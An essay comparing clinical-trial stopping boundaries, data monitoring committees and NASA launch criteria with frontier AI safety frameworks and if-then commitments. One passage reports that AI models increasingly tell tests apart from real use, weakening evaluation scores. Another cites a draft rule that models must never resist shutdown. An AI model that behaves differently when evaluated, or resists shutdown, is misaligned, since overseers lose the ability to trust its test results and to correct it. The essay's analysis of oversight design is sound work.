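# Predefined stopping rules in clinical trials and launch commit criteria as models for AI development

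## What a predefined stopping rule is

A predefined stopping rule sets out in writing, before a risky activity begins, the conditions under which the activity must stop. Medical researchers write these rules for clinical trials so that a treatment found to be harmful is not continued just because the study has years left to run. Rocket engineers write them for countdowns. Since late 2023, several companies that build artificial intelligence have published similar policies.

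The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 in a trial of hormone therapy during the 1990s. About half took a daily pill of estrogen and progestin, and the rest took a placebo. The trial was due to run until 2005. Its designers had decided beforehand how large an excess of invasive breast cancers in the hormone group would count as a signal of harm. On May 31, 2002, at a scheduled meeting, an independent board found that the excess had exceeded that threshold and recommended stopping the trial. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the trial's public sponsor, agreed, and on July 8 participants began to receive letters telling them to stop taking the pills, as NIH reported in *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002).

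In early February 2026 NASA rehearsed the countdown for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, by fuelling the rocket and running the clock down with no astronauts aboard. With about five minutes left, the leak rate of liquid hydrogen spiked, and the ground launch sequencer, an automatic control system, stopped the count. NASA (2026) gave up its February launch dates and announced that its teams would review the data, deal with each fault and test again before setting a new date. Engineers fitted new seals, and NASA (2026) reported that the hydrogen stayed within allowable limits in a second rehearsal on February 19. The crew lifted off on April 1.

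### The four parts

A complete stopping rule has a trigger, an action the trigger requires, a person or body with the authority to take that action, and a condition that permits a restart.

| Part | Hormone trial, 2002 | Artemis II rehearsal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breast cancers in the hormone group cross a preset boundary | The hydrogen leak rate spikes |
| Action | Women stop taking the pills; clinic visits continue | The countdown halts and the team drains the tanks |
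| Authority | The board recommends, the institute decides | The launch sequencer acts automatically |
| Restart | None: treatment ended for good | Data review, repairs and another fuelling test |

Suppose a simplified hydrogen rule requires the launch director to halt the count if the concentration passes the limit, and allows the count to resume only after an hour under the limit. Without the number, the rule becomes "halt if the leak looks dangerous", and engineers argue about what "dangerous" means with minutes to go. If the rule doesn't specify an action, they can agree that the leak is over the limit and still disagree about whether to hold, slow the fuel or carry on and watch. If it doesn't name who decides, each engineer waits for another to speak. Without a restart condition, a halt lasts until the most senior or least patient person ends it, or it has no end in sight, and people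 become slow to call one.

In *Apollo Experience Report*, a NASA review of the rules that governed the Moon flights, Keyser (1974) warned that failing to act because nobody had settled who was responsible "can be just as disastrous as the wrong action".

The action can be smaller than shutting everything down. In February 2026 NIH, the US medical research agency, halted one arm of a stroke-prevention trial after its monitoring board found more safety events and little prospect of benefit, according to Fierce Pharma's *NIH stops Xarelto arm of stroke trial*. Artemis II also had a smaller stop, hours before the larger one. When hydrogen concentrations first exceeded the limit, the team shut off the flow into the rocket's core stage and used troubleshooting procedures developed after Artemis I, according to NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal*. The team let the connection warm up so that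 its seals could settle, then resumed filling the tanks.

### What it differs from

An alarm gives people information and leaves the response to them. The hormone trial had alarms for two years before it was stopped. In 2000 and 2001, the board recommended telling participants about a small increase in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women on hormones, and the investigators did so. But the board advised continuing the trial because, as NIH explained, the numbers had not crossed the safety boundary and the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

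An emergency stop is a means of halting something, such as a valve, a switch or a command that ends a program. Having one does not give anyone a reason to use it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Who Can Say No?* about a draft code of conduct from Microsoft AI, which says the company's models must never resist shutdown. They think the rule is right for the models, but it doesn't specify who controls the switch or who decides to use it.

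Approvals are decided case by case. On the evening Artemis II launched, one battery's temperature read out of range. The team continued the countdown while it investigated, and concluded that the sensor was at fault (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026). Shortly before launch, the launch director polled the team and got a "go". People making decisions this way can use everything they know at the time, including things that no rule-writer foresaw. But the decision also depends on who is making it, and the same evidence may lead to a yes one day and a no the next.

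A discretionary pause is a halt that someone chooses to make when no earlier rule requires it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the biologists who voluntarily stopped certain genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s, wrote safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California, and then resumed. Such a pause may be wise, and Asilomar is the usual example of one that was. But outsiders cannot plan around it, because the people who paused were equally free to continue.

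### Why decide early

The most obvious reason to set a stopping rule in advance is pressure. On May 27, 2020, two astronauts were strapped into a SpaceX capsule for the Demo-2 mission, and the president and vice president of the United States were at NASA's Kennedy Space Center to watch. NASA reported that lightning, anvil clouds and atmospheric electricity each broke the written launch criteria at times that day, and that SpaceX called off the launch 17 minutes before liftoff. A weather officer quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *So Close, But No Cigar* (2020) said the weather would have cleared within ten minutes of the scheduled launch time, but the launch could not wait. Because the criteria were already written, the team only had to check whether the readings broke them. Without the criteria, it would have had to decide how much lightning risk to accept, with the president on site and the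 weather about to clear. One canceled launch doesn't prove that the team would have chosen badly without a rule.

Sometimes there is no time to choose a response. By Keyser's account, Apollo flight controllers had analysed about 80 percent of in-flight problems beforehand and written down what to do. They practised the rules in simulations and rewrote those that called for data or time they would not have. They used the same kind of reasoning to solve the other 20 percent in flight. Keyser thought this less desirable because it left little or no time to test the answer.

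Even if a drug does nothing, chance will sometimes put one group well ahead while a trial has few patients. A researcher who checks the results every month and can stop at any time has many opportunities to mistake such a gap for an effect. Trial designers therefore limit the number of checks and usually require stronger evidence to stop at the early ones. A researcher who wants to continue can also abuse the freedom to choose when to stop, by repeatedly waiting for one more month of data.

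The amount of evidence that should end a trial also depends on how bad the harm is, which is a value judgement. Garnet Anderson, the biostatistician who led the hormone trial's analysis, said of breast cancer that "we set the bar lower to monitor for it", because the disease is so serious. If the investigators had made that choice in 2002, after seeing the cancer counts, critics could fairly have accused them of picking the result.

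People who run an activity may also profit if it continues. About six million American women were taking the two hormones together when the trial stopped. A drug company, Wyeth-Ayerst, supplied the trial's pills but did not make the decision to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a larger conflict of interest in AI, where investors have bet on rapid development. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

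A written rule also gives other people something to check. The hormone trial's investigators could report in *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) that the breast cancer statistic had exceeded its stopping boundary and that an overall index showed the treatment's risks outweighing its benefits. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, if nobody writes the pass mark down first, it moves to wherever the result landed. They concede that a rule only moves discretion to the people who define the trigger, measure it and verify that it has been crossed. A company could always choose a trigger that no plausible result would reach.

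Ulysses is the standard image for this kind of self-binding. In Homer's *Odyssey*, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders until the ship is past. The crew hold the authority, and the condition for releasing him is clear. But the goddess Circe had already described the Sirens to him, so he could choose a precaution that suited them and tell when the danger was over. The hormone trial's designers had a similar advantage because they named breast cancer as the main adverse outcome to watch for. Engineers who know that hydrogen leaks and burns have it too. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the older mechanisms they collect, including Ulysses, suited risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo.

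### Endpoints and frontier AI

An endpoint is an outcome that researchers measure and count in a trial. In the hormone trial, the primary endpoint was coronary heart disease, defined as a nonfatal heart attack or a death from the disease, and the primary adverse endpoint was invasive breast cancer. The investigators counted 290 breast cancers across the two groups. The rate was 26 percent higher among women on hormones than among those on placebo, or about 8 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. No doctor would notice an excess that small among her own patients. To find it, the investigators needed a placebo group, a diagnosis that doctors could agree on and five years of counting cases.

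A NASA launch team has no such tally and can halt a countdown without waiting for explosions. Sensors measure hydrogen, and engineers understand how hydrogen leads to fire well enough to set a limit on it.

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. It makes a model in a training run, a long and expensive computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. A model evaluation tests what the finished or half-finished model can do, or how it tends to behave. A frontier safety framework is the developer's published policy on which abilities or risks require which safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.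 Many of the commitments in these frameworks take the if-then form described in a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

That reads like a stopping rule, but it is hard to tell when its trigger has been met. The primer's main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The direct test would resemble a clinical trial in which one group used the model, a control group worked without it, and both tried to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and draw conclusions from the scores. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes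 those scores harder to trust.

Other AI harms may build up through many small incidents, which seems closer to what happens in a trial. But the Carnegie Endowment primer describes these harms as a poor fit for commitments made in advance, because they may be too hard to anticipate. It suggests noticing and reacting to them instead. The hormone trial's board could track harm that built up slowly because someone had decided years earlier which disease to count and in whom.

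Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Clinical trials ease a similar dilemma by counting endpoints as they accumulate, and launch teams ease it by measuring a quantity whose link to disaster they understand. It is less clear what AI developers can borrow from either practice when the harm they fear cannot be counted as it accumulates.

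## Statistical stopping boundaries in clinical trials

The hormone trial's board checked its results repeatedly before it recommended stopping. In the 1960s statisticians measured how much repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm, and they spent the next two decades working out corrections. Each correction is a stopping boundary for interim analyses, which are planned looks at the data while the trial is running. The trial's test statistic must cross the boundary before anyone considers ending the trial early.

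### Why repeated looks mislead

The usual test statistic is the z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by the standard error, which is the typical size of the differences that chance alone produces. If a treatment does nothing, the z-score falls above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5 percent of the time. A researcher who tests once, at the end of the trial, and reports an effect whenever the z-score passes either limit will wrongly report one for 5 percent of ineffective treatments.

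If a researcher tests for an effect at the 5 percent level both halfway through a trial and at the end, her overall chance of a false alarm is 8.3 percent. If the two tests were independent, her chance of avoiding a false alarm in both would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, and her error rate would be 9.8 percent. The true rate is lower because half the patients in the final test were also in the first, so the two results tend to agree.

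In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations for longer series of tests. They asked, among other things, how likely a researcher is to get a "significant" result within the first 50 tests. In *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, a standard textbook, Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006) used the 1969 method for up to 20 tests and simulated a million trials for larger numbers. The probability for 50 tests is about 32 percent.

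| Looks at the data | False positives, equally spaced looks | False positives if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

Published guides sometimes misstate the false positive rate for repeated looks at the data. *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)*, for example, gives 23 percent for five looks, which is the rate for independent tests. The looks in a trial are close to independent only when the data grow enormously between them, say from 10 patients to 10,000. If each look is tested at the 5 percent level, the rate is 14 percent for five evenly spaced looks and 19 percent for ten.

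Very early looks at the data add most of the risk of a false alarm, because that risk depends on the proportion by which the data grow between looks. A board that takes four equally spaced looks in the first tenth of a trial therefore runs the same risk as one that spreads four looks evenly over the whole trial.

### Raising the threshold

The remedy is to raise the threshold until the risk of a false alarm over the whole trial falls back to 5 percent. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same higher threshold at every look. To find it, one assumes the treatment does nothing, adds up the chances of first crossing a candidate threshold at each look, and adjusts the candidate until the total is 5 percent. For five looks, the threshold is 2.413.

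Pocock's rule sets a high threshold for the end of a trial. A final z-score of 2.2 would convince most people if nobody had looked at the data earlier, but it fails under Pocock's rule, so the trial needs more patients. In an example from the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), a set of course slides, a trial needs 165 patients per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a single final test, and 195 with four looks under a Pocock-type boundary. Pocock now advises against his method, though some boards use it to watch for harm.

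Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published an alternative in 1979 that needs only 168 patients in the same example. With the trial divided into five equal batches of patients, each batch gets its own z-score, and the method keeps a running total of these scores. If the treatment has no effect, the typical size of the total after *i* batches is √*i*, so dividing the total by √*i* gives the trial's overall z-score. O'Brien and Fleming set a fixed boundary of 4.562 for the running total. The overall z-score therefore has to reach 4.562 after one batch, 3.226 (4.562/√2) after two, and 2.040 (4.562/√5) after five.

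So it is very hard to stop early, and the final test is almost the same as a test in a trial with no interim analyses. Trial designers like both properties. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, note that early in a trial, the patients are not always typical of later ones, few events have occurred, and random assignment may not yet have balanced the groups.

The oldest and simplest rule comes from Haybittle, who suggested in 1971 that trials use a z-score threshold of 3 at every interim look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. Peto and colleagues later proposed something similar. The overall false alarm rate under this rule is slightly above 5 percent. A stricter version allows a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm at each of four interim looks and 4.6 percent at the final analysis, so the total cannot exceed 5 percent, however the looks are spaced.

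However, it has the odd flaw that a trial can succeed just after the evidence for the treatment has weakened. Proschan and colleagues imagine a trial with a z-score of 2.8 at the fourth look, which is too low to stop. The last batch of patients then does worse on the treatment than on the control, and the final z-score drops to 2.06. The trial still succeeds, because the final threshold is 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is the steepest one that rules this out.

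### Looks at unplanned times

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's methods both assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks at the data, but monitoring boards don't meet that way. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. Its board had planned seven looks with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. At the sixth look, the z-score was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and after long discussion the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the meetings had followed the calendar, so the number of deaths between them varied. They also asked what the threshold would have been if the board had decided to meet again a month later.

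Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, answered by treating the permitted error as a budget. The designers fix in advance how much of the budget the trial may have spent by any given point. They measure progress by the information fraction *t*, which is the share of the planned patients or deaths that has accrued so far. Half of the 5 percent goes to false claims of benefit, and the most popular spending function for that half is:

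α\*(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√*t*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a z-score falls below *x* when the treatment has no effect. The formula's value is close to zero early in the trial and reaches the full 2.5 percent at *t* = 1.

The University of Washington slides apply this method to a trial planned to last until 200 patients have died. The board first looks after 58 deaths, when *t* is 0.29 and 0.003 percent of false-positive probability has been used. The threshold is a z-score of 4.00, which chance alone would exceed 0.003 percent of the time. The next look comes after 110 deaths, when the cumulative false-positive budget has grown to 0.25 percent. The threshold is now 2.81, which makes the probability of crossing at either look by chance 0.25 percent. At the end of the trial, the threshold is 1.97. Each threshold can be calculated without knowing when the next look will be.

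A board could try to cheat by scheduling extra interim analyses when the results are close to the stopping boundary. According to DeMets and Lan, deliberate abuse could at worst double the error rate, but with the commonly used spending functions the increase is no larger than could reasonably happen by accident.

RALES, a heart failure trial, narrowly missed its stopping threshold at the fourth interim look, in March 1998. There had been 304 deaths on placebo and 241 on the treatment, a gap that chance would produce about once in 400 tries in a single test. The z-score was 3.02 and the threshold was 3.04, according to the table in *Experience collecting interim data on mortality*. By the fifth look, five months later, the z-score had risen to 3.75 and the threshold had fallen to 2.79.

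### One trial through five looks

These are the thresholds for five equally spaced looks, with an overall error rate of 5 percent split evenly between benefit and harm. The last column uses the spending function above. Its first entry comes from Lan and DeMets; Proschan and colleagues give 4.88 instead.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto | Lan-DeMets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 | 4.90 |
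| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 | 2.03 |

A hypothetical trial of a heart drug has 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo. The endpoint is death within a month. The board reviews the results each time another 200 patients in each group have completed their month.

At the first look, 40 of the 200 placebo patients have died (20 percent) and 25 of the 200 on the drug (12.5 percent). The difference is 7.5 percentage points. With 65 deaths among 400 people, the standard error is 3.7 points, so the z-score is 2.03. The later looks use the same calculation.

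| Look | Patients per group | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | Apparent cut in deaths | z-score | Rules that stop the trial here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 25 | 38% | 2.03 | Unadjusted 1.96 |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | 53 | 34% | 2.56 | Pocock |
| 3 | 600 | 120 | 84 | 30% | 2.77 | O'Brien-Fleming, Lan-DeMets |
| 4 | 800 | 160 | 120 | 25% | 2.63 | None |
| 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 156 | 22% | 2.57 | Haybittle-Peto |

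Under every rule, the board eventually concludes that the drug works. The rules differ in how long that takes and in how effective doctors then believe the drug to be. A board using Pocock's boundary would report a 34 percent reduction in deaths, and one using Haybittle-Peto would report 22 percent. But after the second look, 120 more patients die on placebo and 103 on the drug. If the drug caused that difference, continuing the trial to get the more accurate estimate led to 17 deaths that the drug would have prevented.

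### Separate boundaries for harm and futility

The boundaries described so far are symmetrical, so they require evidence of harm to be as strong as evidence of benefit before a trial stops. Proschan and colleagues show why few boards would accept this, using the example of a trial in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with five looks and about 1,000 patients per group. Suppose 20 percent of the control patients have died by the first look. An O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary would stop the trial for benefit only if 4.1 percent or fewer of the treated patients had died. A mirror-image boundary for harm would let the trial continue unless more than 42.6 percent had died, which is more than double the control rate.

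With a Pocock-type boundary on the harm side, the trial would stop at 30.6 percent. This boundary is easier to defend at the first look, but its threshold is still high at the end, which makes it too strict there. Proschan and colleagues suggest a compromise that spends a one-sided 5 percent budget in proportion to *t* to the power 1.5, which gives thresholds of 2.61, 2.33, 2.14, 1.99 and 1.85. They add that no boundary of this kind has an ideal shape for safety, and that a board may act before the data cross one.

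A trial can reasonably stop for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to stop for benefit. Participants agreed to take part on the understanding that they would be told if the risks grew. Lan and DeMets point out that nobody runs a placebo trial to prove that a new treatment is harmful. A benefit has to convince doctors who were not involved in the trial before it changes medical practice, but a suspected harm only has to be convincing enough that giving the drug to the next patient seems wrong. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, add that limited trial funding is better spent on treatments that are likely to work.

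Tyson and colleagues also see a danger in stopping too readily for harm. Early evidence of harm is as prone to exaggeration as early evidence of benefit, and a board that wrongly rejects a good treatment deprives future patients of it. They conclude that the threshold for harm should probably be lower than the threshold for benefit, but that nobody knows exactly how much lower.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that calm irregular heartbeats, an effect that doctors took as a surrogate endpoint for survival. The investigators were so confident in the drugs that they proposed a test that could detect only benefit, but the board added a matching boundary for harm. By April 1989, 48 of an expected 300 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests had occurred, 35 of them among patients on the drugs. The z-score was 3.22 in the direction of harm, past the threshold of 2.97, and the trial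 dropped two of its three drugs.

A futility boundary is a rule for stopping a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit. It usually relies on conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result given the data so far. Suppose the invented heart trial was designed to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20 percent to about 14.5 percent, but this time the third look shows 120 deaths on placebo and 125 on the drug.

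The calculation again uses the running total, rescaled to equal the ordinary z-score when the trial ends. After 60 percent of the patients, the total is −0.28, and it must rise by at least 2.24 to reach the final threshold of 1.96. If the drug is as good as the designers hoped, the total rises by 3.24 on average over a full trial, so the remaining 40 percent of patients should add about 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The required rise is 0.94 above that average, or about one and a half standard deviations, and the probability of a rise at least that large is 7 percent. If the drug is only as good as it has looked so far, the probability is practically zero.

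Proschan and colleagues report that trials typically stop for futility when conditional power, calculated with the effect the designers originally hoped for, falls below 10 or 15 percent. Stopping whenever it falls below 10 percent only slightly raises the chance of missing a real effect. In a trial that already had a 10 percent chance of missing one, the chance would rise to about 11 percent.

Some trials set harsher limits. *Predicting clinical trial results based on announcements of interim analyses* describes one that planned six interim looks as it accumulated 592 events. From the third look onward, at about 312 events, the trial would stop for futility if the treatment was doing even slightly worse than the control. Stopping for success at the third look required a result that would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

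A trial can be worth completing even if it has a low chance of success. Tyson and colleagues give the example of a trial comparing two treatments already in use. Even if it finds no significant difference, the result may lead doctors to choose the cheaper or less invasive treatment, and researchers can later pool the data with those from other trials.

### What early stopping does to the answer

In the invented trial, the apparent benefit shrank from 38 percent to 22 percent as the data came in. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, looked for the same pattern in real trials. They found 91 trials that had been stopped early for benefit and matched them with 424 that addressed the same 63 questions but had not been stopped early. Reviewers who could not see the results judged whether each match was close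 enough.

For each question, the comparison used relative risk, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group, so 0.8 means a 20 percent reduction. On average, the relative risk in the trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the completed trials (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials found a 20 percent reduction, the trials stopped early would typically have found a 43 percent reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

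The gap depended on how many deaths, heart attacks or other events the truncated trial had counted. The ratio was 0.37 with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 with 200 to 500, and 0.88 with more than 500. A formal stopping rule made no significant difference once the number of events was taken into account. Truncated trials are often small. Half of the 143 reviewed in *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) had stopped after 66 events or fewer.

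Several statisticians objected to the comparison. The biostatistician Steven Goodman had already argued in 2007 that estimates from trials with statistical stopping guidelines differ little from the truth on average, according to I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* In a letter answering Bassler and colleagues, Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) wrote that the bias is negligible and that the study had sorted trials by their results. A trial stops early because its results look unusually good, so a group of such trials will look better than the rest even if none of them is flawed.

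Suppose a drug cuts deaths by 20 percent, and each half of a trial's patients shows a cut of either 10 or 30 percent, with equal probability. The board stops the trial at halfway if it sees 30 percent. Half of all trials stop there and report 30 percent. The others show 10 percent in the first half and either 10 or 30 percent in the second, so they report 15 percent on average. Truncated trials therefore report twice the average effect of completed ones, and neither group's average is correct. But the completed trials have twice as many patients, so the average of all the trials, weighted by size, is exactly 20 percent.

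Goodman and colleagues are right about that average, and right that excluding truncated trials from it would create its own bias. But their argument doesn't help a doctor who has only the one trial that stopped and reported 30. Bassler and colleagues had also compared the truncated trials with all trials on each question, including the truncated ones, which is closer to the comparison Goodman favours, and the ratio was still 0.85. In their reply to the letters, they argued that real trials differ from the simulations because successes are more likely to be published and because an apparent success discourages further trials.

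Three other critics, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, accepted that trials stopped early tend to overestimate the treatment effect. But they argued that statisticians can shrink the estimate with methods that trial authors use too rarely, and that a modest exaggeration is a poor reason to keep giving people a placebo when a treatment saves lives.

That trade is good if the benefit is real and nothing else is wrong with the treatment. I.M. Matters, a publication for internal medicine doctors, describes a trial of beta-blockers given around the time of surgery. The trial stopped after 20 primary endpoint events, when the drugs appeared to cut deaths by 80 percent, and hospitals adopted their use as a quality target. A later trial of more than 8,000 patients ran to completion. It found that the drugs reduced heart attacks by about 30 percent but doubled disabling strokes and raised deaths by about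 30 percent.

### What the mathematics presupposes

All of these boundaries need a countable endpoint. DeMets and Lan say that no method of interim analysis can be applied until the trial's main question has been stated clearly. That is usually easy for benefit, but Proschan and colleagues write that the most important endpoints for harm are often unknown when the trial begins. Even familiar harms can be missed when they are recorded under different names. In their sample table of side effects, strokes appear under four names, with counts of 2, 1, 3 and 2 in the treated group and 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the control group. No single line looks alarming, but the totals are eight strokes in the treated group and one in the control group.

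The z-score measures a difference between groups, so it requires a comparison group. Some patients in the arrhythmia trial died before random assignment, while doctors were still adjusting their doses, and nobody took that as a warning because some deaths are expected among people with heart disease. Researchers learned that the drugs were killing people only by comparing treated patients with the placebo group. A company that releases an AI model to everyone on the same day has no comparison group.

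The thresholds also assume that a trial has many participants, and that they are similar enough for each new batch to resemble the last. The 1.96 figure comes from the bell curve, which describes averages over large numbers of people and fits small samples badly. Calculating the information fraction requires an estimate of how many events the full trial will produce, and even experienced teams get this wrong. The arrhythmia trial's board first used an estimate of 425 events and later one of 300.

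Finally, a stopping boundary works only if harm accumulates gradually. A board that meets twice a year can protect later patients only because earlier ones were hurt first, a few at a time and in numbers the investigators were prepared to risk. By the time the arrhythmia trial crossed its boundary, 35 people on the drugs had died suddenly or suffered cardiac arrest. If a harm strikes everyone at once, or is so severe that a single case is too many, every interim look will show zero cases until it is too late to stop.

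## How data monitoring committees decide

In many large trials, a data monitoring committee compares the results with the stopping boundary. The committee consists of a few outside experts who can see how each treatment group is doing while the trial is running. They advise the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) whether to continue, change or stop it. The boards of the hormone and beta-blocker trials were data monitoring committees.

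The idea of a data monitoring committee goes back to 1967, when outside advisers to America's National Heart Institute proposed that a committee of outsiders watch the results of a long trial. Somebody had to monitor the results to protect participants, but nobody could expect the people who had designed the trial, or were running it, to judge them objectively. This history comes from *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the American drug regulator, the FDA, on how the committees should work.

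The draft is meant to replace a 2006 version, but in late July 2026 the FDA still listed it as neither final nor in effect. Even a final version would only be advice. American regulations require a committee only for emergency research in which some patients cannot give consent. The FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. It adds that a short trial may end before a committee can usefully meet, and that its sponsor can build in a pause before each dose increase.

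NIH has had its own monitoring policy for the trials it supports since 1998. In November 2026 it proposed extending the policy to all the clinical research it supports, almost two-thirds of which consists of studies other than trials. Riskier studies would get closer monitoring. CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy* gives January 6, 2027 as the deadline for comments.

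### The charter and the members

Each committee works under a charter, which sets out the questions it will address, when it will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend. The FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. CTTI, a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, sets the start of enrolment as the deadline (CTTI 2025). A committee that rewrote its procedures partway through a trial would already know which treatment was ahead, and that knowledge could influence the changes. For the same reason, the FDA says members should have no part in redesigning a trial once they have seen the results for each treatment group.

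The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the data monitoring committee's members. Most are doctors who know the disease or researchers who know how trials run, and at least one is a biostatistician. The FDA suggests considering a medical ethicist when a trial is unusually risky. A separate statistician, who has no vote, prepares and presents the results.

Members may accept payment for their work on the committee, but they should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also counts strong opinions as a conflict, so a cardiologist known for championing a drug is usually a poor choice to monitor its trial, even if she owns no shares in the company.

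Applied strictly, these rules would exclude most people who understand the treatment, since experts in a field tend to have worked with the companies in it. CTTI would let members stay if they disclose minor ties, such as having served several years earlier on a committee for a different product from the same sponsor. It is stricter about hospitality, and advises against meeting at the sponsor's offices or anywhere "particularly luxurious".

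The sponsor often chooses the data monitoring committee's members, pays them and drafts their charter. The members are independent only in the sense that they should have nothing to gain from a particular result, and that the sponsor shouldn't see the comparisons on which they base their advice.

### Open and closed sessions

A typical meeting begins with an open session, which the sponsor and investigators may attend. It covers recruitment, dropouts and data quality. Then everyone leaves except the committee members and the statistician who prepared the results, and the committee reviews deaths, side effects and other outcomes by treatment group. The FDA treats these results as unblinded even if the groups are labelled only A and B.

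The secrecy protects the trial from bias by the people running it. An investigator who knew the new drug was ahead might recruit different patients or look harder for benefits in one group. Ethics review boards, which approve trials and follow their progress, generally see only the combined figures for both groups, so the committee is often the only body that could notice a harm that shows up as a difference between them.

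Committees also need to see a treatment's benefits to judge whether its harms are acceptable. Extra bleeding may be acceptable in a drug that prevents many deaths but not in one that does nothing. CTTI says members should be able to request extra analyses or call a meeting without telling the sponsor, which might otherwise guess from the request that something was wrong.

After most meetings, the committee advises continuing the trial as designed. It can also suggest pausing enrolment until it has resolved a doubt, lowering a dose, excluding patients who seem especially at risk, or telling participants about a new danger and asking for their consent again.

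### The sponsor has the last word

The committee's advice does not bind the sponsor. If the two disagree, CTTI recommends that they first try to resolve the disagreement. If they can't, the sponsor decides, and sends its decision and reasons to regulators and ethics boards along with the committee's written recommendation. Those bodies may then act on their own. The regulators who license the drug would therefore know if the sponsor ignored a warning, which probably explains more of the committee's influence than its formal powers do.

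Trial protocols, the documents that set out how each trial will run, often combine exact numbers with discretion. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes a trial of chemotherapy given around an operation for bowel cancer that has spread within the abdomen. The protocol calls for stopping the trial after 80 patients if fewer than half of those in the experimental group complete the operation, or if major complications are at least 20 percent higher in that group. The steering committee makes the final decision, but it must tell the ethics committee if it departs from the advice it receives.

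A trial of strict blood sugar control in intensive care had a longer sequence of checks. According to *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, a statistician first compared hospital deaths without knowing which group was which. If a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1.7 percent of the time, the statistician adjusted for how ill the patients had been at the start and tested again. The board would learn which group was which and consider whether to recommend a stop only if the difference passed both tests. The steering committee could reject a recommendation to stop, but would then have to inform the ethics committee and meet the board.

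Sponsors sometimes continue a trial after its monitors recommend stopping. *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines*, a 2022 lecture by the biostatistician Janet Wittes, describes two examples, the ANCHOR and MARINA trials in age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. The monitors recommended stopping although no boundary existed, and the trials continued.

### Rules or guidelines

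Many people in the field object to the words "rule" and "boundary" and prefer "guideline". Wittes says the lines are boundaries that committees use as guidelines. The latest standard for trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asks researchers to describe their "stopping guidelines" and to name who will make the final decision.

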